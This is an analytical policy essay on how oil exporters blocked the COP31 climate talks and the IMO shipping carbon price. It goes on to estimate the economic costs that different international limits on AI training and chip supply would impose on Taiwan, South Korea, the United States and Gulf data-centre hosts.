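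Saudi Arabia's refusal is harder to defend than the EU's, because the EU was asking for words that every party, including Saudi Arabia, had accepted three years earlier. In the closing plenary, the Saudi delegate, speaking for the Arab Group, accused others of trying to "cherry pick" results from other negotiations, according to *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme* (Chatterjee, 2026). That complaint also counts against the Saudi position, because the pact that the exporters were ready to accept took carbon capture from the Dubai paragraph, gave it a target and a date, and did not mention the transition.

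The EU's position was itself weak on finance. Developing countries criticised the lack of progress on climate finance and on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief. Even the Marshall Islands, which rejected the pact alongside the EU, complained that its partners had come "with empty hands". A better financial offer might have won over some African governments and left the Arab Group more isolated.

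The United States was not there to broker a compromise because President Donald Trump had withdrawn it from the UN climate process, and China kept a low profile. Grace Fu, Singapore's environment minister, told Reuters that without one or two major players the boundaries of the discussion had become less clear. An active American delegation would not necessarily have rescued the pact. The Trump administration opposed a carbon price on shipping alongside Saudi Arabia, and it would probably have taken the Saudi side in Antalya too.

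### What the exporters gained

The exporters kept the transition away from fossil fuels out of new decisions at three conferences in a row. They also helped block an extension of the programme for cutting emissions, which Switzerland called the only space for discussing the subject. Russia and the Arab Group objected to a paragraph linking that programme to the global stocktake. China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, proposed deleting the paragraph, but Russia still did not agree, and the item went to the next session under rule 16.

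But they lost the carbon capture target along with the pact, and the Dubai decision remains in force. They also could not prevent the Paris Agreement or the national plans governments have submitted under it. *COP31 Outcomes* (2026), from the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, puts expected warming at about 2.6 to 2.7°C under current commitments, down from around 4°C before Paris. Much of that improvement comes from cheaper technology as well as diplomacy.

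Some delegates thought the exporters were obstructing the talks because they were losing elsewhere. Mattias Frumerie, Sweden's chief negotiator, called the blocking "an expression of the fact that we are accelerating the transition", according to Reuters' *Can climate diplomacy build on the collapse of COP31?* (2026). Chris Dodwell of Impax Asset Management, an investment firm, said COP decisions no longer influence investors much because economics now drives the transition. If he is right, the exporters are winning arguments over texts that have little effect on oil demand. But Dodwell was talking about renewable energy, and a weak text may matter more in poor countries that need public money to build it.

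### Overruling an objector

COP presidents overruled Bolivia in Cancún in 2010, and Russia and its two supporters in Doha in 2012. Bolivia had argued that the Cancún texts were far too weak and would allow dangerous warming. It threatened to go to the International Court of Justice, but the Cancún decisions stood, and they established the Green Climate Fund.

The victory in Doha was less complete, because a conference president can overrule a delegation but has no power over what its government does afterwards. Russia, whose dispute was over the spare emission permits left from Kyoto's first period, retaliated the following June. The new Kyoto targets also needed ratification by three quarters of Kyoto's parties, and took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

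Presidents have also declared decisions adopted before countries that wanted more could object. In Dubai, Sultan Al Jaber did this with the decision on fossil fuels before the small island states had entered the room. In Baku, the Azerbaijani president of the talks adopted a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance before India could object. An Indian delegate then called the adoption "stage-managed".

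In Antalya both sides were too large to overrule, whereas only one objector was overruled in Cancún and three in Doha. If Kurum had gavelled through a text with the words on fossil fuels, the Arab Group, Russia and probably others would have objected. The EU's 27 members and at least six other states opposed the final text.

### The attempts to introduce voting

Since 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed a more lasting remedy, which is to amend Articles 7 and 18 of the convention so that the parties can vote as a last resort. This avoids the deadlock over draft rule 42 because the convention lets a three-quarters majority adopt an amendment when consensus fails.

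Three quarters of the parties would have to ratify the amendment before it took effect, and it would then bind only those that had ratified it, so Saudi Arabia could stay out and argue that a majority vote had no force against it. The proposal must also get onto the agenda, which the parties adopt by consensus. On 9 November 2026 they again held it "in abeyance", leaving it on the list without discussing it, according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026).

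The parties discussed their decision-making under another item. At a consultation on 12 November, Tuvalu asked for a working group to examine voting options. Monaco supported the request, but the Arab Group replied that consensus was "the only way forward". The Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Switzerland and Mexico, proposed adopting the draft rules with a voting rule, capping the size of delegations, and holding COPs every two or three years. It also wanted expiry dates for agenda items held in abeyance. The parties could not reach consensus on any of these proposals, so under rule 16 the question went to the next session.

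Voting might not have given the EU and the islands what they wanted in Antalya. If all 197 states had voted, a two-thirds majority would have required 132 votes, two more than the number of states said to support the letter. If Chatterjee and Kung are right about the opposition, the proposal would have failed by a wide margin. A simple majority, which Panama wanted, would have required only 99 votes. But the final text, which left out fossil fuels, could also have passed under that rule, because the developing countries willing to accept it may have formed a majority. The EU and a few islands were able to stop it because adopting it required consensus.

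### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can decide by majority vote. In 2025 and 2026 its members tried to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, and many of the same oil exporters opposed it. The dispute is therefore a useful test of whether exporters' ability to block climate policy depends on consensus.

*Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) explains the plan, called the Net-Zero Framework. Shipowners would have to cut their fuel's emissions per unit of energy by 4 percent in 2028, with a harder target of 17 percent. They would pay $380 for each tonne by which they missed the 4 percent target, and $100 for each tonne in the gap between the two targets.

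A ship that emits 10,000 tonnes a year on ordinary fuel would miss the easier target by 400 tonnes and pay $152,000. It would pay another $130,000 for the next 1,300 tonnes. The total would be $282,000, or about $28 for each tonne it emits. A group led by Saudi Arabia had proposed targets of 1.9 and 3.2 percent, which would have reduced the bill to about $85,000 at the same prices.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the framework and lost by 63 to 16, with 25 abstentions. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted with the majority. The COP decides by consensus, so 16 open objectors would almost certainly have stopped the decision there. This contrast is the best evidence for the view that consensus protects the exporters.

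The framework still needed formal adoption, which requires a two-thirds majority at the IMO. Members met in London in October 2025 to consider adopting it. The Trump administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported the framework. On the last day, 17 October, Saudi Arabia called a vote on adjourning the session for a year and won by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Offshore Energy (2025) reports that Singapore made the motion, while Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia did.

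| | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Approve the framework | Adjourn for a year |
| Saudi side | 16 | 57 |
| Other side | 63 | 49 |
| Abstentions | 25 | 21 |

The votes were on different questions, and a government could want more time without opposing a carbon price. China, for example, voted for the framework in April and for the delay in October. Still, the framework would probably have failed if members had voted on it that day. Even if all 21 abstainers had joined the 49 members that opposed the delay, they would have had 55 percent of the votes, well short of the two thirds needed.

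Winning that vote would not have ended the dispute either. According to the *MEPC ES 2 meeting summary* from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, an adopted amendment fails under the usual procedure if a third of the parties to the relevant treaty reject it, or if those rejecting it represent half of the world's shipping tonnage. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of that tonnage, so persuading a few governments could be enough to block an amendment.

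The framework's prospects partly recovered in 2026. In May the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, declared the talks "back on track" (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*, 2026). *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported in September that the plan was largely intact despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. Members had set aside 4 December to resume the adjourned session.

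They never resumed it, and the IMO gave 30 November to its regular committee instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). By then, several delegations had begun to argue that the treaty on ship pollution did not allow mandatory payments. Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and certification, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

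The members agreed instead on the outline of a weaker package. It replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two at a later date, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It also includes a proposal from a group of countries, among them Saudi Arabia and Iraq, to let shipowners that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, rather than pay into a common fund as the original framework would have required.

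IMO members will resume negotiations in April 2027 and hold another key meeting that October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The first year in which ships must comply has moved from 2028 to 2030. Researchers at University College London had expected the original framework to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, so the two-year delay means roughly $22 billion to $24 billion in lost revenue. Much of that money would have rewarded cleaner fuels and helped poorer countries.

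The IMO's experience shows that consensus rules explain only part of the exporters' success. Under majority voting, Saudi Arabia needed 54 allies rather than a handful, and it found them within six months, with American help that it did not have in Antalya. Nobody can tell from this case whether Saudi Arabia could have won the October vote alone, but its defeat in April suggests that it could not.

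World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries for thwarting a design that most members supported. Those members could have called a vote in December 2026 but did not. They may have doubted that they had two thirds, or shared Dominguez's fear that a divided membership would not carry out the rules. Governments at a COP would face the same problem, because a majority cannot make Saudi Arabia, the United States or Russia reduce emissions.

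A voting rule could still help on questions where a majority can act without the objectors. The parties could vote to welcome a scientific report, extend a work programme or settle an agenda. Obstruction over such matters has taken up a great deal of time in the climate talks.

### Coalitions outside the talks

Governments that are tired of consensus can also work in smaller groups. Colombia and the Netherlands organised a conference on moving away from fossil fuels in the Colombian coal port of Santa Marta in April 2026. Only governments that accepted the aim had reason to attend, so the hosts did not have to negotiate over whether to name fossil fuels. Tuvalu is to host the next one in 2027. Its climate minister, Maina Talia, expects about 90 countries to send representatives, including Britain, Mexico and Nigeria, which belongs to OPEC.

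In Antalya around 80 countries also signed a pledge that electricity will supply 35 percent of the energy consumers use by 2035. Older initiatives include the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose members produce little oil, and the Global Methane Pledge of 2021. More than 150 countries have joined the methane pledge, but it has no means of enforcement, and global methane emissions have not yet fallen as intended.

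Oil exporters have no veto over what a coalition of other countries does. If 90 countries agreed on dates for ending sales of petrol cars, Saudi Arabia could not prevent the loss of oil sales by objecting. Global emissions would fall by less than the coalition's own cuts, though, because a lower oil price would encourage other countries to buy more.

The exporters seem to take these initiatives seriously enough to keep them out of COP texts. Chatterjee and Kung's sources said that some developing countries in Antalya threatened to withhold consensus if the pact included any voluntary initiative. One negotiator suggested that the presidency could issue its own declaration instead. Such a declaration would commit only its signatories, but the exporters could not weaken it.

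### The reforms announced in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, announced changes to how his secretariat works. According to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026), the secretariat will advise COP presidencies more actively on their priorities and negotiating strategies. It will use diplomacy throughout the year to look for obstacles, pay more attention to whether countries carry out what they have agreed, and try to give the conferences more continuity from year to year.

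Better advice could have helped in Antalya, where groups on both sides complained about access and waited more than two days for a new text. An experienced secretariat might have warned the presidency earlier that the EU and the islands would reject a pact that left out fossil fuels. But none of the changes affects a party's power to object. *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that independent experts are also calling for new voting rules.

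Stiell has no authority to introduce voting. As COP31 ended, he said the consensus system can still work. But he also offered the UN's support for any request from the parties for "further evolution of the process". The parties can make such a request at COP32 in Ethiopia in November 2027, when their unfinished discussion of decision-making returns to the agenda under rule 16.

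## What limits on AI would cost economies that sell chips and computing power

Saudi Arabia's conduct in the climate talks is hard to explain without its dependence on oil. A few economies supply nearly all the chips used to train and run AI, and some may depend on those sales in a similar way. No international limit on AI is in force, so any estimate of what one would cost these economies is hypothetical, but trade statistics and company accounts give a rough idea.

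### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips in use but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips for other companies). TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build the kind needed for the most advanced chips.

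Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. Manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the chips into servers and ship them to data centres. Most of the biggest data centres are in the United States, but the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also want to host them because they have cheap energy and money to invest.

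Taiwan holds over 78 percent of the foundry market, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026). Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has a diplomatic reason to stress the island's importance, but the book relies largely on industry forecasts. In one forecast, Taiwan has 61 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips in 2029, compared with 16 percent for the United States, 11 percent for South Korea and 1 percent for China.

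Tung repeats the common comparison of chips with oil. The supply of both is concentrated, but an AI chip works for years, whereas petrol can be burned only once, so existing data centres would keep running if chip deliveries stopped.

### How much each economy earns from chips

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to results it published on 17 November. Data centre products brought in $107.6 billion of this, or 93 percent, and the company expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

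Nvidia kept $67 of every $100 in sales as operating profit, much of which is rent, after spending about $25 on making its products and $8 on research and other running costs. The low-cost oil exporter in the earlier example kept $81. Nvidia's net income for the six months to October was $125 billion, more than Saudi Aramco earned in the first nine months of the year.

Nvidia's gross profit (its sales minus production costs) is running at about $350 billion a year, which is only 1.1 percent of America's GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

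South Korea depends on chips far more. Its exports reached a record $121.64 billion in November 2026, of which chips made up $62.98 billion, or 51.8 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. A year earlier, monthly chip exports were only about $17 billion. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) puts exports at about half of the economy, so chip exports equal roughly 26 percent of GDP. Some of that pays for imported materials and equipment. If three quarters of the value is added in South Korea, which is plausible when memory prices are this high, the chip sector contributes about 19 percent of GDP.

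How much Taiwan could lose from limits on AI depends on which exports count. Integrated circuits, the statistical category for most chips, earned $31.17 billion of the island's $96.76 billion in exports in October 2026, or 32 percent (何, 2026, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*). With servers and other electronics included, the share was 83 percent (EconoTimes, 2026, *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*). This broader share was 74 percent for all of 2025, up from 44.8 percent in 2017 (Taiwan's central bank, *近期 AI 發展趨勢對台灣經濟影響*).

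No official figure for the chip sector's share of Taiwan's GDP is as clear as the export data. Focus Taiwan's *ITRI raises output growth forecast for Taiwan semiconductors* (2025) reports that Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute forecast output of NT$6.5 trillion for the sector in 2025. GDP was about NT$28 trillion, but dividing output by GDP would overstate the sector's share, because output includes the cost of materials and counts some chips twice, once when a foundry makes them and again when a design company sells them. If 60 percent of the output was value added, the sector's share was about 14 percent. The share cannot have been above 38 percent, which was the share of all manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025, according to Trading Economics. The chip sector's share has probably risen since, as chip exports in October 2026 were 63 percent higher than a year before.

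ASML had sales of about €33 billion in 2025. Those sales minus production costs equaled about 1.5 percent of Dutch GDP, so by this measure the Netherlands is closer to the United States than to Taiwan.

| Economy | Product | Share of goods exports | Rough share of GDP | Share of stock market value, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 69 percent | 25 percent | About 65 percent (Aramco) |
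| South Korea | Chips | 52 percent | 19 percent | About a third (Samsung and SK Hynix) |
| Taiwan | Chips | 32 percent | 14 percent | Over 40 percent (TSMC) |
| United States | Nvidia's products | Small | 1 percent | 7 to 8 percent of the S&P 500 index (Nvidia) |

By these measures, South Korea's dependence on chips is getting close to Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil. But chip exporters' public finances depend much less on chips than Saudi Arabia's do on oil. The Saudi state controls Aramco, while the Taiwanese state owns only about 6 percent of TSMC and foreign investors own most of the rest. Taiwan taxes company profits at 20 percent, the United States at 21 percent and South Korea at up to about 25 percent, so most of the profit goes to shareholders, at home or abroad.

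Chip income still matters to government finances. When memory prices slumped in 2023, South Korea's chip exports fell by almost a quarter. Samsung and SK Hynix made losses at home and paid no corporate tax the following year. Partly as a result, corporate tax revenue fell by about 18 trillion won, or roughly 5 percent of all national tax revenue. Even so, the economy grew by about 1.5 percent in 2023. Chips were a much smaller part of the economy then, so a similar slump would hurt more today.

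### Three kinds of limit

The cost of an AI limit depends heavily on what governments restrict. Companies use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and a rule that restricts only training still lets companies run existing models.

| Limit | Sales lost | Sales that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Extra chips for runs above the cap | Chips for running models, experiments and smaller training runs |
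| Cap on the total supply of AI chips | Everything above the quota | The quota, possibly at a higher price |
| Full halt to advanced training and to AI chip deliveries | All new AI chips | Chips for phones, cars, ordinary computers and other uses |

A cap on the largest training runs would limit how many calculations a company could use to train one model. A company that had bought 100,000 chips for a bigger run could still use them to serve customers. Such runs also use less computing power than their publicity suggests. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and on running models for users rather than on the final training of the models it released.

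The direct loss of sales would therefore be small. The indirect loss could be larger. Companies buy chips partly because they expect bigger models to attract more customers, and if the cap kept models from improving, those customers might not come. But researchers also improve models without using more compute, so the effect is hard to predict.

A supply cap would directly reduce chip sales, by an amount that depends on whether it limits yearly sales or the total number of chips in use. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each lasting five years, and buys 5 million new ones a year (these numbers are invented). About 2 million of the new chips replace worn-out ones, and 3 million add to the total. If governments froze the total at 10 million, yearly sales would fall by 60 percent, to 2 million, even though no data centre would have to switch anything off.

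ASML is especially vulnerable to an end to growth in chip production because it sells the machines that chip factories need to expand. If a chipmaker buys 5 machines a year as replacements and 20 to raise output, its orders fall from 25 to 5 when it stops expanding. ASML would lose 80 percent of that customer's orders even though the chipmaker still sold as many chips as before.

A full halt would end sales of new AI chips, though existing models could keep running until the hardware wore out. If governments halted only the training of advanced models, Nvidia could still sell chips to run existing models, and the losses would be much closer to those from a cap on training. If an agreement did not specify which kind of halt it meant, the chip economies could not calculate their potential losses.

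### A formula for the loss

The loss to an economy can be written as a share of its GDP:

loss = v × a × d × (1 − r)

Here v is the chip sector's share of GDP, a is the share of the sector that depends on AI, d is the share of AI demand that the limit removes, and r is the share of the lost sales that other uses replace. Unlike the oil formula, this one assumes constant prices and allows for sales to other buyers.

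Suppose that chips make up 15 percent of GDP, 40 percent of the sector depends on AI, the limit removes 30 percent of AI demand, and other customers replace half of the lost sales. The loss would be 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent of GDP. If oil is a quarter of Saudi GDP and importers stopped buying 30 percent of it, with no other buyers, the same formula would give a loss of 7.5 percent. Most of the difference arises because chips have other uses and other customers.

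The available figures give reasonable values for v, but a is harder to find. For Nvidia, a is about 93 percent. TSMC told investors that AI accelerators, its term for the main AI processors, brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, and the broader category of high-performance computing nearly 60 percent. A value of 45 percent for Taiwan lies between TSMC's two figures and makes v × a about 6.3 percent of GDP.

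A forecast by Yuanta, a Taiwanese financial group, provides a check on this number. Yuanta calculated that if TSMC's AI shipments grew by 43 percent in 2026 instead of 33 percent, Taiwan's GDP growth would be 0.64 percentage points higher, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The difference between the two growth rates equals a tenth of 2025's shipments. If that tenth is worth 0.64 percent of GDP, all of 2025's shipments were worth about 6.4 percent.

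The close match is partly luck, because Yuanta seems to have counted servers as well as chips. It expected the extra shipments to add 4 percentage points to export growth, which makes sense only if servers are included. Taiwan's statistics agency expected servers and related goods to make up almost 40 percent of exports in 2026, up from about 30 percent in 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth forecast to 9.64%*, 2026). Yuanta's numbers also imply that each extra dollar of AI exports adds only a little over 20 cents to GDP, because a server built in Taiwan contains many imported parts. Taiwan would therefore lose much less than the export figures suggest.

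South Korea's chip exports rose from about $17 billion in November 2025 to $63 billion a year later. If AI caused nearly all of that increase, the share of chip exports that depends on AI (a) is at least 0.7, because some of the original $17 billion also depended on AI. That share includes the memory in AI servers and also the extra income from higher prices for ordinary memory, which has become scarce because manufacturers have moved production to high-bandwidth memory (박, 2026, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*). South Korean companies therefore earn more from selling memory to phone makers, and would lose that extra income too if AI were limited.

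The next table combines these figures with illustrative values of d and r for each limit.

| Limit | d | r | United States (Nvidia only) | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | 5 percent | 50 percent | 0.03 percent of GDP | 0.2 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Supply cap | 30 percent | 50 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.9 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Full halt | 100 percent | 20 percent | 0.8 percent | 5.0 percent | 10.6 percent |

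A full halt would cause a severe recession in South Korea and a serious one in Taiwan. A cap on training runs would cost either economy less than an ordinary forecasting error. The South Korean figures are the least reliable because they use an exceptional month as the baseline. If memory prices fell by half for reasons other than AI limits, v and a would both shrink, and so would the loss from any limit.

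The replacement rate r can be very high when demand exceeds supply. Nvidia used to get 20 to 25 percent of its data centre revenue from China and other destinations that American export controls later restricted. Its latest forecast assumes no sales of data centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Yet its revenue has kept rising because other customers wanted more chips than it could deliver. A worldwide limit would be different because it would restrict those customers too.

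Without AI customers, chipmakers would have to sell more chips for phones, cars and computers, probably at lower prices. SK Hynix could switch some of its production back to ordinary memory, but the extra supply would end the shortage that makes ordinary memory so profitable. SK Hynix might then replace half of its lost volume but much less than half of its lost income.

### What the formula leaves out

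The formula counts only the chip sector, although other industries also benefit from the AI boom. Taiwan's central bank has argued that the island does not suffer from "Dutch disease", in which one booming export crowds out the rest of the economy. It pointed out that Taiwan's older industries have links to the AI business, according to Focus Taiwan. Nan Ya Plastics, for example, makes glass fibre cloth for AI products. These links help older industries while demand grows, but they would also spread the losses from an AI limit beyond the chip sector.

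Investment and household spending would suffer too. Taiwan's statistics agency expects private investment to grow by 14.9 percent in 2026 as chip companies and their suppliers add capacity, and says company profits, wages and dividends are supporting consumption, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). A halt would remove much of the reason for that investment, so Taiwan could easily lose more than the 5 percent in the table.

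The baseline is as much of a problem here as it was for oil. In February 2026 the agency expected Taiwan's economy to grow by 7.7 percent that year. It raised the forecast to 9.64 percent in May, 11.05 percent in August and 13.28 percent in November. This total increase of 5.6 percentage points in nine months is larger than the formula's estimate of what a full halt would cost. The agency lists wider American export controls and local opposition to data centres among the risks to its forecast.

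### When scarcity would make sellers richer

A supply cap would cost chip sellers money if prices stayed constant, but if customers want more chips than the quota allows, they will bid up the price, and the sellers may earn more from fewer chips. Governments would enforce the cap, so chipmakers would not have to agree among themselves to hold back output, as OPEC's members do.

Suppose a company sells 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, and each costs $8,000 to make. Its profit is $220 billion. If a cap then limits it to 8 million chips a year, it must charge $35,500 per chip, 18 percent more, to earn the same profit. If the price rises to $45,000, its profit increases to $296 billion.

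Something similar happened to Japanese companies in the 1980s. In 1981 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. The cars became more expensive there, and Japanese manufacturers made good profits on them. In 1986 the two governments agreed on minimum prices for memory chips, and the Japanese government urged companies to restrain production. By 1988 memory was scarce and very profitable for the Japanese makers.

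The current memory shortage also shows how much buyers will pay, though it comes from rising demand rather than a cap. The contract price of a standard memory chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to 박. But sellers cannot raise every price, even in a boom. The price of flash memory, which is used for storage, fell from $30.60 to $28.20 between October and November.

However, a supply cap would enrich sellers only under some designs. If governments auctioned the right to buy or sell chips under the quota, most of the extra income from scarcity would go to their treasuries. If the treaty also banned large training runs, customers might want fewer chips than the quota allowed, in which case the quota would not raise the price.

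A company with enough market power may already have been charging the most profitable price before the cap. Any cap would then reduce its profit, but only slightly at first, because a higher price would make up for most of the lost volume. In the example, such a company would lose less than 1 percent of its profit from a 20 percent cut in sales. Nvidia could probably charge somewhat more, since its customers are waiting for chips, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

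High prices also attract competitors. Samsung, which had lost money on memory chips for years, began to make profits when Japanese companies held back supply in the late 1980s, and by the early 1990s it was the world's largest maker of memory. High world prices could likewise help a country outside an AI treaty build up its own chip industry. Customers could also keep their chips longer or write software that needs fewer of them.

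Some economies in the supply chain might not gain. In the example, TSMC would make a fifth fewer processors, and the memory makers would sell a fifth less memory for them. If Nvidia kept the whole price increase, the United States would gain and Taiwan and South Korea would lose. TSMC could demand a larger share of the increase because Nvidia has few other manufacturers to choose from, but the split would depend on their contracts.

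Taiwan buys scarce parts as well as selling them. Its import prices were 22.33 percent higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because electronic components such as integrated circuits and energy such as crude oil had become more expensive, according to Taiwan's central bank (2026). Chao and Huang reported that the statistics agency expected component shortages to raise consumer prices for technology products. A Taiwanese server maker that pays more for South Korean memory can pass the cost on to American customers during a boom, but perhaps not if a limit on AI reduced their demand.

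### Why data centre hosts could lose more

A data centre owner is in a weaker position than a chip designer if demand falls. Nvidia can eventually order fewer chips from TSMC, but a data centre owner has already borrowed money for the building and the chips, and has often agreed to pay for electricity for ten years or more, whether or not it uses the power.

Suppose a host borrows $30 billion at 7 percent interest to build a one-gigawatt data centre and must repay the loan over six years. Its payments are about $6.3 billion a year. It has also agreed to buy a gigawatt of power around the clock at $50 per megawatt-hour, which costs about $440 million a year. If customers pay $12 billion a year for the computing power, the host has more than $5 billion left for staff, maintenance and profit. If an AI limit halves that income, the host is about $700 million a year short of covering its loan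 and power bills, before paying for staff and maintenance.

The kind of limit matters even more to hosts than to chip sellers. A cap on new chips would help a host that already had chips, because it could charge more as computing power became scarcer. The same cap would ruin the plans of a host that had a finished building and a power contract but no chips. A full halt that let existing models run would have much the same effects, at least until the chips wore out. A cap on training runs would do little harm to hosts that mainly serve users of existing models, but a host that had built an enormous cluster for one AI company's next training run might lose its only customer.

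Both Gulf hosts are still at an early stage of building data centers. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia set up an AI company, Humain, under its sovereign wealth fund. Hosting brings in very little compared with oil. But state-owned companies and funds are paying for much of the construction and supplying much of the power, so the Gulf governments would bear more of the loss from an AI limit than the governments of Taiwan or South Korea would if a private chipmaker lost the same amount.

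According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. The new total is more than three times its revenue for that quarter. If Nvidia suddenly had to stop delivering chips, it would have to pay for components it could not use or persuade its suppliers to release it from the commitments. TSMC and the memory makers have spent heavily on factories that earn nothing when idle. Some of their customers have signed long-term supply agreements, which may protect the chipmakers' income for a while unless the contracts excuse customers whose governments forbid the purchase.

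## Whether chip and compute exporters would act like oil exporters

A government that would lose a lot of export income from a limit has a reason to resist it, but not all such governments do. Norway and Colombia depend on oil exports, yet both have supported stronger climate decisions than Saudi Arabia would accept. Chip exporters might behave like any of these three countries, so predicting their response requires knowing why Saudi Arabia differs from the other two.

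### Four oil producers compared

| Country | Proven oil left, at 2020 output | Savings | Conduct in the climate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | More than 70 years | Large fund, much of it invested at home | Leads the opposition to naming fossil fuels |
| United Arab Emirates | More than 70 years | Very large funds for about a million citizens | Presided over the Dubai decision |
| Norway | About 11 years | Fund of about $2 trillion, all invested abroad | Rejected the Antalya pact, which did not name fossil fuels |
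| Colombia | About 7 years | Very little | Co-hosted the Santa Marta conference on leaving fossil fuels |

Oil and gas earn more than half of Norway's income from goods exports. But the Norwegian government puts its petroleum income into a fund worth more than $350,000 per resident and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund each year. If oil demand fell, Norway would save less, but its next budget would hardly change. Most of its customers are European governments that want stronger climate decisions, so blocking those decisions would damage relations with its neighbours. Norway still licenses new exploration, and it was among the winners of the mock award for unhelpful countries at the Dubai talks, according to a list in De Pryck and colleagues.

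Colombia has no such cushion, and oil and coal made up nearly half of its exports in 2024. Yet the government of Gustavo Petro, president from 2022 to 2026, stopped awarding exploration contracts and called for a treaty to phase out fossil fuels. With only about seven years of proven oil reserves left, Colombia had little to lose from a fall in demand in the 2040s. Petro's opponents wanted more drilling, so the country's position also depended on who was in power.

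The Emirates are the most awkward case, because their reserves would last as long as Saudi Arabia's. Sultan Al Jaber, who presided over the Dubai talks, also ran the state oil company. The company planned to spend at least $150 billion over four years to expand fossil fuel production, according to The New York Review of Books' *‘Every Molecule of Hydrocarbon Will Come Out’*. A failed conference would have embarrassed the hosts, and the text they helped to pass did not limit anyone's output. In other years the Emirates can leave the arguing to Saudi Arabia.

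If Saudi Arabia weakens a climate decision, other exporters such as Norway also sell more oil, without having to object themselves. An exporter that stays quiet may therefore be less willing to accept a limit than it appears.

Depledge and colleagues think Saudi Arabia differs from most countries because it believes obstruction best serves its national interest. The comparison suggests some reasons for that belief, but four countries are too few to show which matters most.

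### Seven conditions for obstruction

An exporter has a motive to obstruct when its rent is large and concentrated in few hands, its assets have no other use, and it expects the loss to last. Saudi Arabia meets all three conditions, while Norway has turned much of its oil into foreign shares and bonds, and Colombia has little oil left to protect.

The other four conditions make obstruction easier. The exporter has a veto, a treaty clause to claim under, allies, and little risk of being punished for objecting. Saudi Arabia can block decisions because the climate talks work by consensus. It can make claims under Article 4.8 of the climate convention, and it has allies in the Arab Group. Other governments have rarely punished it for objecting.

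No AI treaty exists, so chip exporters have no clause to claim compensation under. Whether their losses would last depends on the terms of any AI limit. The table compares the economies on the other five conditions. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence in this section and the trade figures given earlier.

| Condition | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | United States | China | Gulf data centre hosts |
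|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, concentrated rent | Yes, but mostly private | Yes, but mostly private | Small share of the economy | Small share of the economy | Small share of the economy | Not yet |
| Assets with no other use | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Largely |
| Veto | Not in the UN | Only under consensus | Only under consensus | Yes, by refusing to take part | Yes, by refusing to take part | Only under consensus |
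| Allies | Few in the UN | Other chip makers | The EU | Several | Many developing countries | The Arab Group |
| Little to fear from saying no | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

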